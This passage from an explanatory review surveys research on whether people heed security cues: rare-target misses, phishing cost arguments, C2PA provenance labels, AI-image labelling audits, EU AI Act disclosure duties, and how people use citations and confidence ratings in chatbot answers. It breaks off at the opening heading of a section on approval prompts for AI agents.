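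Some studies have not found this effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, mention a large radiology study that also found no significant effect. Their own experiment, which suggests that many misses happen because people press the wrong key, asked 20 people to search pictures for tools such as hammers and gave half of them a key to take back their previous answer.

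| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People who could correct themselves used the correction key almost entirely for tools they had missed, so they had seen many of them but pressed "no" out of habit. Their miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% when tools were rare, and with ten people in the group, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. This evidence therefore doesn't support Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity doesn't raise the error rate when people can correct their mistakes. Whether people can correct a mistake still matters for security, because someone who realises a second too late that a login page was fake can't take the password back.

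Slowing people down doesn't seem to help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempted remedies and reports that the effect survived a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the picture the person hadn't looked at. In the paper's own experiments with students, adding extra pictures that always contained a target reduced the effect. The evidence suggests that this worked by making targets seem more common, and it did little to help people find kinds of target that the extra pictures rarely showed.

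### Telling the explanations apart

All three explanations predict that people will ignore most signs most of the time, so a low rate of checking isn't evidence for one over the others. They differ on who fails to check, when, and what would help.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What should restore checking |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | People skip the check deliberately and can say why | A cheaper check, or more to lose |
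| Habituation | The response weakens each time the sign appears | A rest, or a new appearance |
| Prevalence | People who are trying still miss rare dangers | More frequent dangers, real or planted |

The employees who broke security rules to get their work done fit the first row. They knew what to do and were paying attention, so a training course would only have taken up more of their time.

The app-store experiment fits the second explanation. Rarity can't explain that decline, because over a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. The effort of refusing an app also stayed about the same for three weeks and was the same for both groups, which differed only in how the warning looked.

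Sawyer and Hancock's clerks fit the third explanation, since everyone handled the same number of messages and only the share of attacks varied. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards reduced the prevalence effect, so people were not giving rare targets all the effort they could. But when reward and rarity pulled in opposite directions, rarity had more influence. Paying people to be vigilant would therefore probably help a little.

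Outside the laboratory, these explanations overlap. A person who clicked through Chrome's old certificate warning in under two seconds might have judged it not worth reading, or might have come to see it only as an obstacle. A sensible decision to skip a harmless warning can also become a habit, so that after fifty repetitions the person skips a different warning without deciding to.

### Whose losses count

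The result of the cost rule depends on whose losses are counted. An employee who falls for a phishing email might lose an hour, while the employer loses $50,000. If the loss in the earlier example is $50,000, the five-second check is worth making even if only about one email in a million is an attack. The employer should therefore want the check, but the employee has little reason to make it, which is the conflict that Beautement and colleagues found. Private users also put other people at risk, since someone who accepts a false key exposes their friend's messages as well as their own.

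This objection only partly weakens Herley's argument. The $60 million figure for phishing covered losses across the whole United States, whoever bore them, and the advice to read web addresses still cost far more than it could save. But the figure left out the cost to banks of support calls and damaged reputations, which Herley thought might exceed the direct losses. Resetting the passwords of a tenth of Wells Fargo's customers, for instance, would have cost $48 million. Adding such costs would narrow the 164-fold gap but still leave it very large. The objection is much stronger where one person's mistake can expose a whole organisation.

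Attackers can also change the base rate, which the rule treats as outside anyone's control. Sawyer and Hancock suggest that an attacker could deliberately keep attacks rare so that the people watching for them do worse. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues make a similar point about professional network defenders in *Cyber Vigilance*, warning of deception that would "hack the human rather than the machine". Attackers can also exploit timing. Suppose an employee checks 90% of payment requests in the morning but only 30% in the last hour before a holiday. The employee's average might look acceptable, but a thief who knows the office's habits will send the false invoice in that last hour and face a 30% chance of a check.

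Averages are a better guide to ordinary fraud than to targeted attacks, because a mass phisher can't time an email to suit each of a million recipients. But even in ordinary fraud, the attack rate depends partly on how many people check. When Herley's 0.37% was recorded, some people did read web addresses, which made some phishing fail. One person could stop checking without changing that figure, but if everyone stopped, phishing would be more profitable and probably more common.

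## Do labels showing where an image came from change what people believe?

A provenance label is a visible mark showing how a piece of media was made or edited, or that a record of this exists. Some labels reassure viewers, such as an icon that opens a photograph's history, and others warn them, such as an "AI-generated" tag. In experiments, both kinds changed what people believed, though usually only a little, and people also drew conclusions from the labels about things the labels don't cover. Outside experiments, many AI-generated pictures have no label.

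### How a picture carries its history

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include camera makers, news organisations and AI companies, publishes a standard for recording a media file's history. The records, called Content Credentials, rely on digital signatures and certificates, as HTTPS does.

1. A camera, editing program or AI image generator writes statements about the picture, such as when and where it originated, what edits somebody made and whether AI was involved.
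2. The software ties this record to the picture with a code computed from the picture's data. If anyone changes the picture afterwards, the code no longer matches.
3. The software signs the record, and a certificate names the signer, for instance the company that makes the editing program.
4. If somebody edits the picture in another program that supports the standard, that program adds a new signed record and keeps the old one as part of the history.
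5. An app or website that displays the picture checks that the record still matches it, that the signature is valid, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

C2PA advises designers to reveal an image's record in stages. Viewers first see a small pin-shaped icon, which leads to a short summary giving the signer's name and how the image originated. A further step opens the full record, including the edits. The icon is a passive indicator, and viewers must ask for most of the information to see it.

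Under the guidance, websites should not put the icon on top of the picture, where a forger could paint a copy, as phishers did with the padlock. But the system may have the same problem as certificate warnings. If a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the standard, then lightens it in a program that doesn't, the signature check fails, and C2PA suggests warning viewers that the record is incomplete. C2PA expects such failures to be frequent until more software supports the standard, so viewers who take the warning as a sign of forgery will usually be wrong.

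### What a valid record proves

A valid record from a trusted signer shows that the signer vouched for certain statements about a file, and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since. It doesn't show that the statements are true, as C2PA stresses in its public explainer. For example, the camera may have recorded a photograph's location, or the photographer may have typed it in. Someone could also photograph an AI-generated picture on a good screen, and the camera's record would correctly describe the result as a photograph.

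A valid record doesn't show that the caption is true either. A genuine photograph of a 2019 flood keeps its valid record when somebody posts it as today's flood. The date in the record would show that the caption is false, but only to a viewer who opened the record and compared the two.

A missing record proves very little. A screenshot doesn't include the record, and many platforms strip it out when somebody uploads a file. Stripping destroys the record for good unless the creator keeps a second copy online, which software can find through an invisible watermark or by matching the picture itself. Even a record that survives may have gaps, because people can modify a file without updating its history, as C2PA (2025) acknowledges in a white paper. Until most genuine pictures still have their records when people see them, a missing record will be as weak a sign of danger as a missing padlock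 was in 2007.

### Detailed labels raised trust in news outlets

The largest experiment on Content Credentials found that they made people trust news outlets more. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway previews of six news articles. Three came from an outlet that the public in the participant's country trusts and three from one it trusts less (in Britain, BBC News and The Sun). The photographs had either no label or a label with the icon and name alone, a summary or the full record. The table gives the average ratings without a label, on scales from 1 to 7, and how much each label added.

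| Label under the photograph | Origin of the picture is clear | Pictures are credible | Trust in the outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average rating) | 3.12 | 4.06 | 3.91 |
| Icon and name only | +0.37 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| Summary | +1.51 | +0.54 | +0.29 |
| Full record | +2.01 | +0.77 | +0.50 |

The large gains in the first column are unsurprising, because the questions were about whether it was clear who had created the picture, when, and how it had been edited, and the fuller labels gave that information. Trust in the outlet is a better test of whether labels change beliefs. People rated the less trusted outlets about one point below the others, and a full record raised trust by about half that gap. The less trusted outlets gained slightly more from the labels, but the label conditions explained only about 2% of the variation in each person's trust ratings.

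The icon, which readers of a real news site would usually see first, had a much smaller effect. It raised trust by 0.13 points overall but did not raise it in the United States. Trattner and colleagues think their prominent display probably exaggerated the benefits, since news organisations in early trials have preferred smaller, less detailed labels.

### Did the outlets deserve the extra trust?

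A label that helps people judge images should raise trust in honest ones and lower it, or at least not raise it, in dishonest ones. The experiment used only genuine stock or news photographs, so it could measure only the first effect and can't show that people trusted the right things.

The researchers also made up details they couldn't find about a photograph, and they used the same placeholder text to describe the edits to every picture. This was reasonable in an experiment about how people respond to labels, but it means people's trust rose partly because of invented details they had no way to check.

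Participants also extended their trust well beyond the picture, since the trust question was about information from the outlet in general. Most of the articles were about finance and economics, and a stock photograph's date and location reveal almost nothing about whether an article on share prices is accurate. People made a similar inference from the padlock when they took "secure connection" to mean "safe website".

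The participants' reaction is partly reasonable. An outlet that publishes the history of its pictures makes it easier for others to catch it misusing one, and a dishonest outlet might avoid that risk. But this justifies trust only if somebody checks and if dishonest outlets can't easily publish impressive records too. Any outlet could attach full and accurate records to its stock photographs while printing false stories beside them.

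In an earlier experiment that included misleading media, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed people provenance labels in a social media setting. The results were more mixed. According to Trattner and colleagues, the labels helped people detect manipulative content but also reduced their trust in credible sources. Participants seem to have confused the reliability of the provenance record with the reliability of the picture.

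More detailed labels don't necessarily change what people do. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested three levels of detail on labels for AI-generated images with 105 participants. The more detailed labels seemed more transparent but did not affect how much people engaged with the images. People engaged with and trusted images more when the subject was low-stakes.

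### What labels do to the pictures without them

If a platform labels only some AI-generated pictures, people may assume that the unlabelled ones are real. A 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues found a similar "implied truth effect" with headlines. Putting fact-checkers' warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe the headlines without warnings.

For *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users in Germany twelve imitation Instagram posts, six with real news photographs and six with pictures made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random for each person. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had really happened, on a scale that the researchers converted to run from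 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

The labels "AI-generated" and "Misleading" each lowered belief in the pictures that had them by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. The wording made no measurable difference, though "Misleading" is a much more serious charge. People may have treated either label as a general reason for caution without thinking much about what it meant. The size of the effect may depend on the setting, because an earlier American study by Wittenberg and colleagues found that an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by only 0.14 standard deviations.

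The labels also raised belief in unlabelled pictures by 0.019, about a fifth as much as they lowered belief in labelled ones. This is an improvement when the unlabelled pictures are real and a problem only when they are fake. Belief in real photographs rose by 0.024. Belief in unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which could be chance, and the study was too small to establish whether the effect differed between the two kinds of picture. The study is therefore good evidence that labels affect belief in unlabelled pictures overall, but its evidence that they raise belief in unlabelled fakes is weak.

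One remedy is to label the genuine items too. Pennycook and colleagues found that adding "verified" labels to some headlines removed the implied truth effect. Doing the same for pictures would mean relying on a reassuring sign, which would have the same weakness as the padlock.

### People judged the claim by the label

A label about how a picture was made doesn't show whether the caption is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (*That's another doom I haven't thought about*, 2025) tested whether people confuse the two. They asked 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union to judge 24 social media posts. Half the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels, a second saw a label on every AI-generated picture, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the pictures.

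The table compares the group without labels with the other two groups combined.

| Picture | Claim | Example | Effect of labels on correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | False | A migrant mob stormed an English hospital | More correct |
| AI-generated | True | Lady Gaga will appear in a television series | Fewer correct |
| Human-made | False | Somebody saw an unknown species in Chernobyl | Fewer correct |
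| Human-made | True | Somebody tried to save ballots from arson | No clear change |

People seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and no label as a sign that it was true. If the labels had made them think harder about every post, they should have judged all four kinds better, but they didn't. The intended benefit was small. People correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't.

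Overall, people shown labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They averaged 0.41 on a standard measure of this ability, compared with 0.47 for people without labels. For someone who leans towards neither answer, that is roughly the difference between getting 58% of the posts right with labels and 59% without. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so it is better evidence that labels didn't help overall than that they did harm.

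The harm also depends on how common true claims with AI-generated pictures are. The researchers couldn't find enough of them on fact-checking websites, so they made some by rewriting the captions of false ones. If such claims are rare on social media, treating the label as a warning is sensible and would mislead people less often than it did in the experiment. The effect on false claims with real photographs is worrying either way, because taking a genuine picture out of context remains a common way to mislead people. Altay and Gilardi, who tested AI labels on headlines, found no such effect on unlabelled items, so it may not apply to every kind of content.

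People continued to rely on the labels when a third were wrong. They also couldn't tell when the labels were reliable. In the group with perfectly accurate labels, 67% said they had noticed unlabeled AI-generated pictures, almost as many as the 72% in the group with errors. The question may have prompted that answer. About three-quarters of the people who had seen the labels still wanted them on real platforms.

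### Outside the experiments

In all these experiments, the people shown the labels knew they had to judge the posts or articles. Höltervennhoff and colleagues even told participants in advance that the platform labelled AI-generated images. The experiments measured how people respond to labels they have probably seen, but not how many people notice a label while scrolling or open a picture's record. The survey on Chrome's padlock had the same limitation, and it greatly overstated how people would behave at a real login page.

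There is little evidence about how labels work in ordinary use. Before their survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held focus groups with 18 people who were more interested in technology than most. Many had not noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them, and some had never heard of such labels. The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, found that small AI labels had no meaningful effect on people's trust or willingness to share. Only a label that covered the whole picture until the viewer removed it made a significant difference, and no platform used one. In browsers, too, warnings that interrupted people worked better than passive indicators.

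None of these studies reports how often people open Content Credentials. The nearest comparison is Chrome's site-information panel, which people in the company-name experiment opened on at most one in 400 page visits. If people open Content Credentials about as rarely, almost nobody will get the half-point gain from seeing the full record.

People often can't notice a label because the platform hasn't displayed one. The news site Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled only 169, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools. Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items.

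| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | about 50% |
| TikTok | about 33% |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

Every platform except Instagram had improved since the first audit. The test items came from well-known companies' tools. Someone trying to deceive people could choose a tool that adds no record, so the platforms probably label a smaller share of deliberate fakes than of the test items.

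Some failures happen because companies store information about an image's origin in different places. According to the IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, OpenAI's images carry it in a C2PA record, while Meta's AI puts it in an older data field. Instagram appears to read the older field but not the C2PA record, and LinkedIn does the reverse. Other platforms read the records but don't show them to users. When The Washington Post uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora to eight platforms, none kept its Content Credentials and only YouTube displayed any sign of its origin, according to an account in the AI Incident Database.

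Labelling only some fakes could increase belief in fakes overall. Suppose that a label lowers belief in a fake by 0.091, as the "AI-generated" label did in the German experiment, and raises belief in each unlabelled fake by 0.019, the average for all unlabelled pictures. Labels would then reduce belief in fakes overall only if the platform labelled more than about 17% of them. With the lower estimate for unlabelled AI pictures alone, 0.011, the threshold would be about 11%. Instagram's 14% lies between these thresholds. This is only a rough guide, because Pawelczyk and colleagues labelled half the fakes, and people who rarely see a label may not read much into its absence.

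### What European law now requires

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose some AI-generated content. In *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026), the European Commission distinguishes between providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers.

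| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of AI that generates media or text | Add machine-readable marks so that software can detect the content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers | Tell people about deepfakes, and about AI-generated text on matters of public interest that had no human review or editorial control | 2 August 2026 |

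The European Union added the December date when it amended the Act in 2026, to give providers of existing systems four more months. That extension has ended, and it never applied to deployers' duty to disclose deepfakes. Companies don't have to mark content that was already in circulation before August, according to the law firm COBALT, although the Commission recommends doing so where feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

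The Commission also endorsed a voluntary code of practice, announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). The code asks providers to mark content in more than one way, which should help when a platform strips out the record of an image's origin but leaves the watermark.

These rules should make it easier for software to recognise AI-generated pictures, but the providers' marks don't have to be visible to people. Whoever uses AI to make a deepfake must label it visibly, but that person may have the most to gain from hiding that AI was used. A social network that only hosts somebody else's picture is neither its provider nor its deployer under these rules, although Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that other EU legislation also puts disclosure duties on large platforms. Whether a viewer sees a label will therefore still depend largely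 on whether the platform reads the mark and displays a label.

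## Do people use the citations and confidence ratings that AI systems show?

Chatbots and search engines often attach links to an AI-generated answer to show where its claims come from. These citations are passive indicators, like the Content Credentials icon, but checking them takes more work because the reader has to open a link, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. Some systems also display a confidence rating, an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, which could help people decide when to check.

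### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports on 900 American adults who let an app record their browsing in March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary on 1% of their visits to pages with an AI summary.

They also clicked ordinary search results less often on those pages, on 8% of visits, compared with 15% for pages without a summary. The summaries may not have caused all of this difference, because Google showed them more often for some kinds of search than for others. Summaries appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word but 18% of searches overall, and a question is more likely to have a short answer that satisfies people.

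The 1% figure may be slightly too low because Pew Research Center counted clicks on only the first three links in each summary. It also collected the summaries by repeating the searches in April, by which time some links may have changed.

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine AI systems and judge whether the answers were accurate. This task gave the students more reason to look at the references, though the researchers didn't mention the references to them. The students engaged with references most when using ChatGPT, hovering over them about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. Their average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most of the systems, and it was high even for one whose references had scored badly for accuracy.

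Twelve students are too few to give a precise rate or to rank the systems. Cursor movements are only a rough guide to attention, since someone can read the name of a cited website without moving the mouse. But these students opened few of the links even though accuracy was their main task, which it isn't for most people using a search engine.

### Checks that leave no click

People who don't open a citation may have no need to check the answer, because they already half know it or don't care much if it's wrong. Skipping the check is then reasonable by Herley's test, since the effort would outweigh the benefit. Others may check the answer somewhere else, as many people did in an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026).

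In the experiment, 199 people got six hard multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer and working links to its sources. The chatbot was right half the time. Participants could use any other source they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. 82 people consulted pages outside AI tools for all six questions, while 63 did so for none. The chatbot's own links made up only 1% of those page visits, so counting only clicks on citations would have made it look as if almost nobody checked.

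These figures probably overstate how much people check in everyday life. Every question came with a "Web Search" button, participants knew that the extension was recording them, and they earned a little extra for accuracy. The split between people who always checked and people who never did is more informative. Whether someone checked outside sources depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the question. People who trusted chatbots more checked less.

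People were also no more likely to consult outside pages when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Visiting more of these pages was not associated with more correct answers. The second result may be due to how Yazan and colleagues chose the chatbot's wrong answers. They used the most common misleading answer in the search results, so somebody who searched the web could easily find the same mistake again.

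Surveys give a similarly mixed picture of how often people check. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time, most commonly by looking for more information online, but only 14 people said they always did. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. Both results can be true because people who check some answers can rely on others unchecked.

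### Researchers and reviewers skip references too

Researchers might check citations more carefully than most people because their work depends on them. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about their habits and received 94 usable replies. Some questions applied to only some respondents, so some of the percentages come from much smaller groups.

| What respondents reported | Number | Share |
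|---|---|---|
| Copy reference entries into papers without checking them | 39 of 94 | 41.5% |
| Cite papers that an AI tool suggested without reading them | 13 of 75 AI users | 17.3% |
| Do not check references thoroughly when reviewing | 23 of 30 reviewers | 76.7% |
| Have never suspected a fake reference when reviewing | 24 of 30 reviewers | 80.0% |

Most respondents got their reference entries from Google Scholar's "Cite" button, so the 41.5% figure doesn't measure how many people trust AI citations blindly. Those entries usually describe real papers, and the likely error in an unchecked one is a wrong title or date. For example, 16 different papers cited a real paper under the same wrong title, possibly because another website's "cite" button supplied it. The 13 people who cited AI suggestions without reading them took a more serious risk, because AI tools sometimes invent references.

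With only 30 reviewers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%, even if they had been a random sample. But they were volunteers, and they were describing their own behaviour, which people tend to make sound more careful than it is.

Skipping these checks may still be reasonable, because fake references have been rare. Xu and colleagues examined 2.2 million citations in 56,381 papers from eight leading computer science conferences between 2020 and 2025. They couldn't trace 603 references to any real work, about one for every 93 papers. A reviewer would therefore have to look up about 3,600 references, on average, to find one fake. The true number of fakes is probably higher, because the software could miss an invented reference that closely resembled a real one. The share of papers with at least one untraceable or seriously wrong reference also rose, from an average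 of 0.89% between 2020 and 2024 to 1.61% in 2025.

A reference can also be real but fail to support the claim, and this takes longer to discover. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who review papers on AI or human-computer interaction. Few said they verified almost all the citations to work they didn't know. The two obstacles they mentioned most were lack of time (87.7%) and difficulty finding the exact statement in the cited paper (63.1%). Fewer than 5% of the people invited took part, so the sample may not be typical.

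The 12 reviewers whom Fang and colleagues interviewed said they looked more closely at citations that supported a paper's main claims, such as how it improved on earlier methods, and often skipped background references. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it requires knowing which claims matter and which look odd. One reviewer said that, without a good knowledge of the field, "90% of the citations can't be verified". Someone asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position, and must also search a whole page for the relevant sentence unless the interface puts the evidence beside the claim.

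### How an unopened citation can raise trust

A citation can affect people who never open it. One person whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said of a chatbot's link that "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". A link read this way reassures people as the padlock does, and an invented or irrelevant source reassures them just as well as a good one. Ryser and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which people trusted AI answers more when they had references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones. Trust typically fell when people checked the references and found them inaccurate.

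In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how sources affect people's decisions. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a fictional AI system that was right half the time. The answers included an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the web themselves.

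Sources and explanations both made people more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. But their effects on what people decided were different:

| Added to the answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | People accepted the answer more often | People accepted the answer more often |
| Sources | People accepted the answer more often, though the effect was smaller | People accepted the answer less often |

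Explanations therefore increased overreliance (accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong), and sources reduced it. The explanations made wrong answers more convincing, and most gave readers nothing to check the answers against. A source that contradicts the answer can change a reader's mind. According to Warren and colleagues, people in this experiment who checked the sources were better at telling when they could rely on the AI, though some still accepted wrong answers.

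The people who opened sources may already have been more careful, so part of their advantage may not have come from the sources. But Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT, and saw some of them use sources to correct its mistakes. One participant asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled on each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources and corrected it. In all, participants overcame a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and they had checked sources in 7 of those cases.

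Citations can therefore reduce or increase overreliance, depending on how many people open them. As an invented example, suppose that 70% of people accept a certain wrong answer when it has no citations, and that adding citations raises this to 75% among people who don't open them and lowers it to 40% among people who do. Citations would then reduce overreliance only if more than about 14% of people opened one. At the 1% rate that Pew Research Center found, they would increase it slightly.

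Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues were supposed to use no outside evidence except the links, so they probably opened more of them than people do in ordinary searches. In everyday use, sources could help less, or even do harm.

People can notice some errors without opening a source. Three of the 12 explanations that the researchers used for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves, and people accepted those answers less often than wrong answers with a consistent explanation or none at all. With only three such cases, something else about those questions could have made people suspicious. But the result fits the think-aloud study, where people who noticed contradictions often asked more questions. One example was ChatGPT's claims that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo and that each had hosted them twice. When a wrong explanation is consistent,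 people don't have this reason to question it.

### What people think "85% confident" means

A confidence rating could help people decide which answers to check more closely. Most people Warren and colleagues surveyed liked the idea, and 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice. Yet asking a chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways they checked answers.

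The same researchers interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29, who had several conflicting ideas of what a confidence rating meant. The table shows what a rating of 85% would mean under each idea.

| What the rating might mean | What a reader could conclude |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | About 15 in 100 such answers are wrong |
| 85% of the answer is accurate | Every such answer contains mistakes |
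| 85% of the answer comes from the cited source | The source itself may still be wrong |
| The AI has already verified the answer | There is no need to check |

Several people moved between meanings during a single interview. The last meaning, that the AI has already checked its answer, is the most dangerous because it gives people a reason to stop checking when the rating should warn them that the answer may be wrong. One person took high confidence to mean "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Most of the eight young people preferred percentages to words such as "high" because percentages seemed more exact, but their interviews show that a precise number doesn't prevent confusion. The sample is too small to show how common each meaning is.

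### Ratings had little effect on what people believed

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one exchange with a chatbot, about caring for a snake plant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong, and the screenshot had one of six designs:

- no indicator
- a label saying that confidence was high or low
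- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons representing sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as a statement that experts agreed

People rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

Across the designs that expressed confidence, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers 3.62. This difference is very small, given that confidence shown as a percentage ranged from 30% to 85%. On average, people rated even low-confidence answers closer to "accurate" than to "inaccurate". They were hardly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which they rated 3.77 and 3.62 respectively.

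The choice of design also mattered little. Before people learned whether the answer was right, trust was highest with the plain confidence label and lowest with the percentage, but the design explained only about 0.3% of the variation in trust. No design changed trust significantly compared with showing nothing. People saw the source icons in a screenshot and couldn't click them, so if an unopened citation raises trust, the effect here was too small to detect.

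Once people learned whether the answer was right, the design no longer had a detectable effect on their trust, and correctness explained almost half of the variation in trust. Confidence ratings are meant for people who don't yet know whether an answer is right, so this result isn't a strong argument against them. The design's weak effect before people knew is the more serious problem.

People's trust in the chatbot fell more after a wrong answer if the chatbot had shown high confidence in that answer. Part of the difference may be because their trust started higher. Still, a developer who displays overconfident ratings would risk losing trust each time a user found a mistake.

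The experiment may understate the effect of ratings in real use. Participants saw only one exchange, had no decision to make and lost nothing if they were wrong. Someone who used the same chatbot for months could learn whether its ratings were worth following, but only if they often found out which answers were right.

### Showing which part of an answer is doubtful

A single rating doesn't tell the reader where an answer is likely to be wrong. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of showing uncertainty to people answering hard medical questions. They randomly divided 192 people among four groups. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw one of these displays:

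- A bar gave one uncertainty score for the whole answer.
- A diagram broke the answer into its main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The researchers call this relation-level uncertainty.
- Red shading marked individual words, with a darker red where the AI model had assigned a lower probability to the word it produced.

Each person answered eight questions, and the AI was wrong on four of them. Participants could open the links in the AI's answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

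| Display | Agreed with AI when it was right | Agreed with AI when it was wrong | Opened a link | Searched the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 56% | 34% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | No significant fall | No significant fall |
| Diagram of claims | 82% | 52% | 32% | 25% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | No significant fall | No significant fall |

Only the diagram significantly reduced outside checking. It seems to have helped people choose which answers to check, cutting web searches mainly when the AI was right. With the diagram, people searched the web for 34% of the wrong answers but only 16% of the right ones. People who saw no uncertainty information searched for 34% of all answers, with no significant difference between right and wrong ones.

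People shown the diagram opened source links more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right. But even for wrong answers, they opened links less often than the group without a display did overall. The diagram therefore probably discouraged some people from opening sources that might have contradicted the AI.

Checking less did not lead to more mistakes in this experiment. People accepted 52% of wrong answers both with the diagram and without any display, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The questions were hard enough that checking didn't always help. One participant reported checking answers carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of them right. Skipping checks could do more harm with easier questions, where a quick look at a source would show whether the answer is right.

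By contrast, people who saw the shaded words agreed with the AI more often overall (73% compared with 67%), and the increase did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. This may be because the shading shows how predictable each word was to the model rather than whether the statement is true. A model can produce a false statement from words to which it assigned a high probability. Readers may then take the lack of red as a sign that the statement is true, much as people in the labelling experiments read meaning into pictures without labels.

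Other ways of expressing doubt have worked better. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which answers beginning "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on the AI when it was wrong. A more impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective. Warren and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

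Whether that trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often the answers are wrong. Suppose that highlighting makes people reject 10 more of every 100 wrong answers and 5 more of every 100 right ones. If half the answers are wrong, as in the experiments by Kim, Yazan and Villavicencio, highlighting prevents two mistakes for every right answer that people needlessly reject. If only one answer in 20 is wrong, people needlessly reject more than nine right answers for each mistake prevented. That could still be worthwhile for a drug dose, where a needless rejection might mean a phone call to a pharmacist, but not for advice on watering a snake plant.

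## Do people catch harmful actions when an AI agent asks for approval or raises an alert?

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, for instance by running commands on the user's computer, editing files, sending messages or paying for things. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can take the harmful action itself. Many agents stop before some of these steps and show an approval prompt, where a person can allow or refuse the next action.

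An approval prompt holds up the action until the person answers, so it interrupts as firmly as a certificate warning. But a browser shows a warning because it has detected something wrong, while an agent usually shows a prompt because the action is of a certain type, such as any command that could change a file. Most actions of that type are harmless, so the person has to work out whether this one is harmful before deciding whether to approve it.

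### Users approve nearly everything

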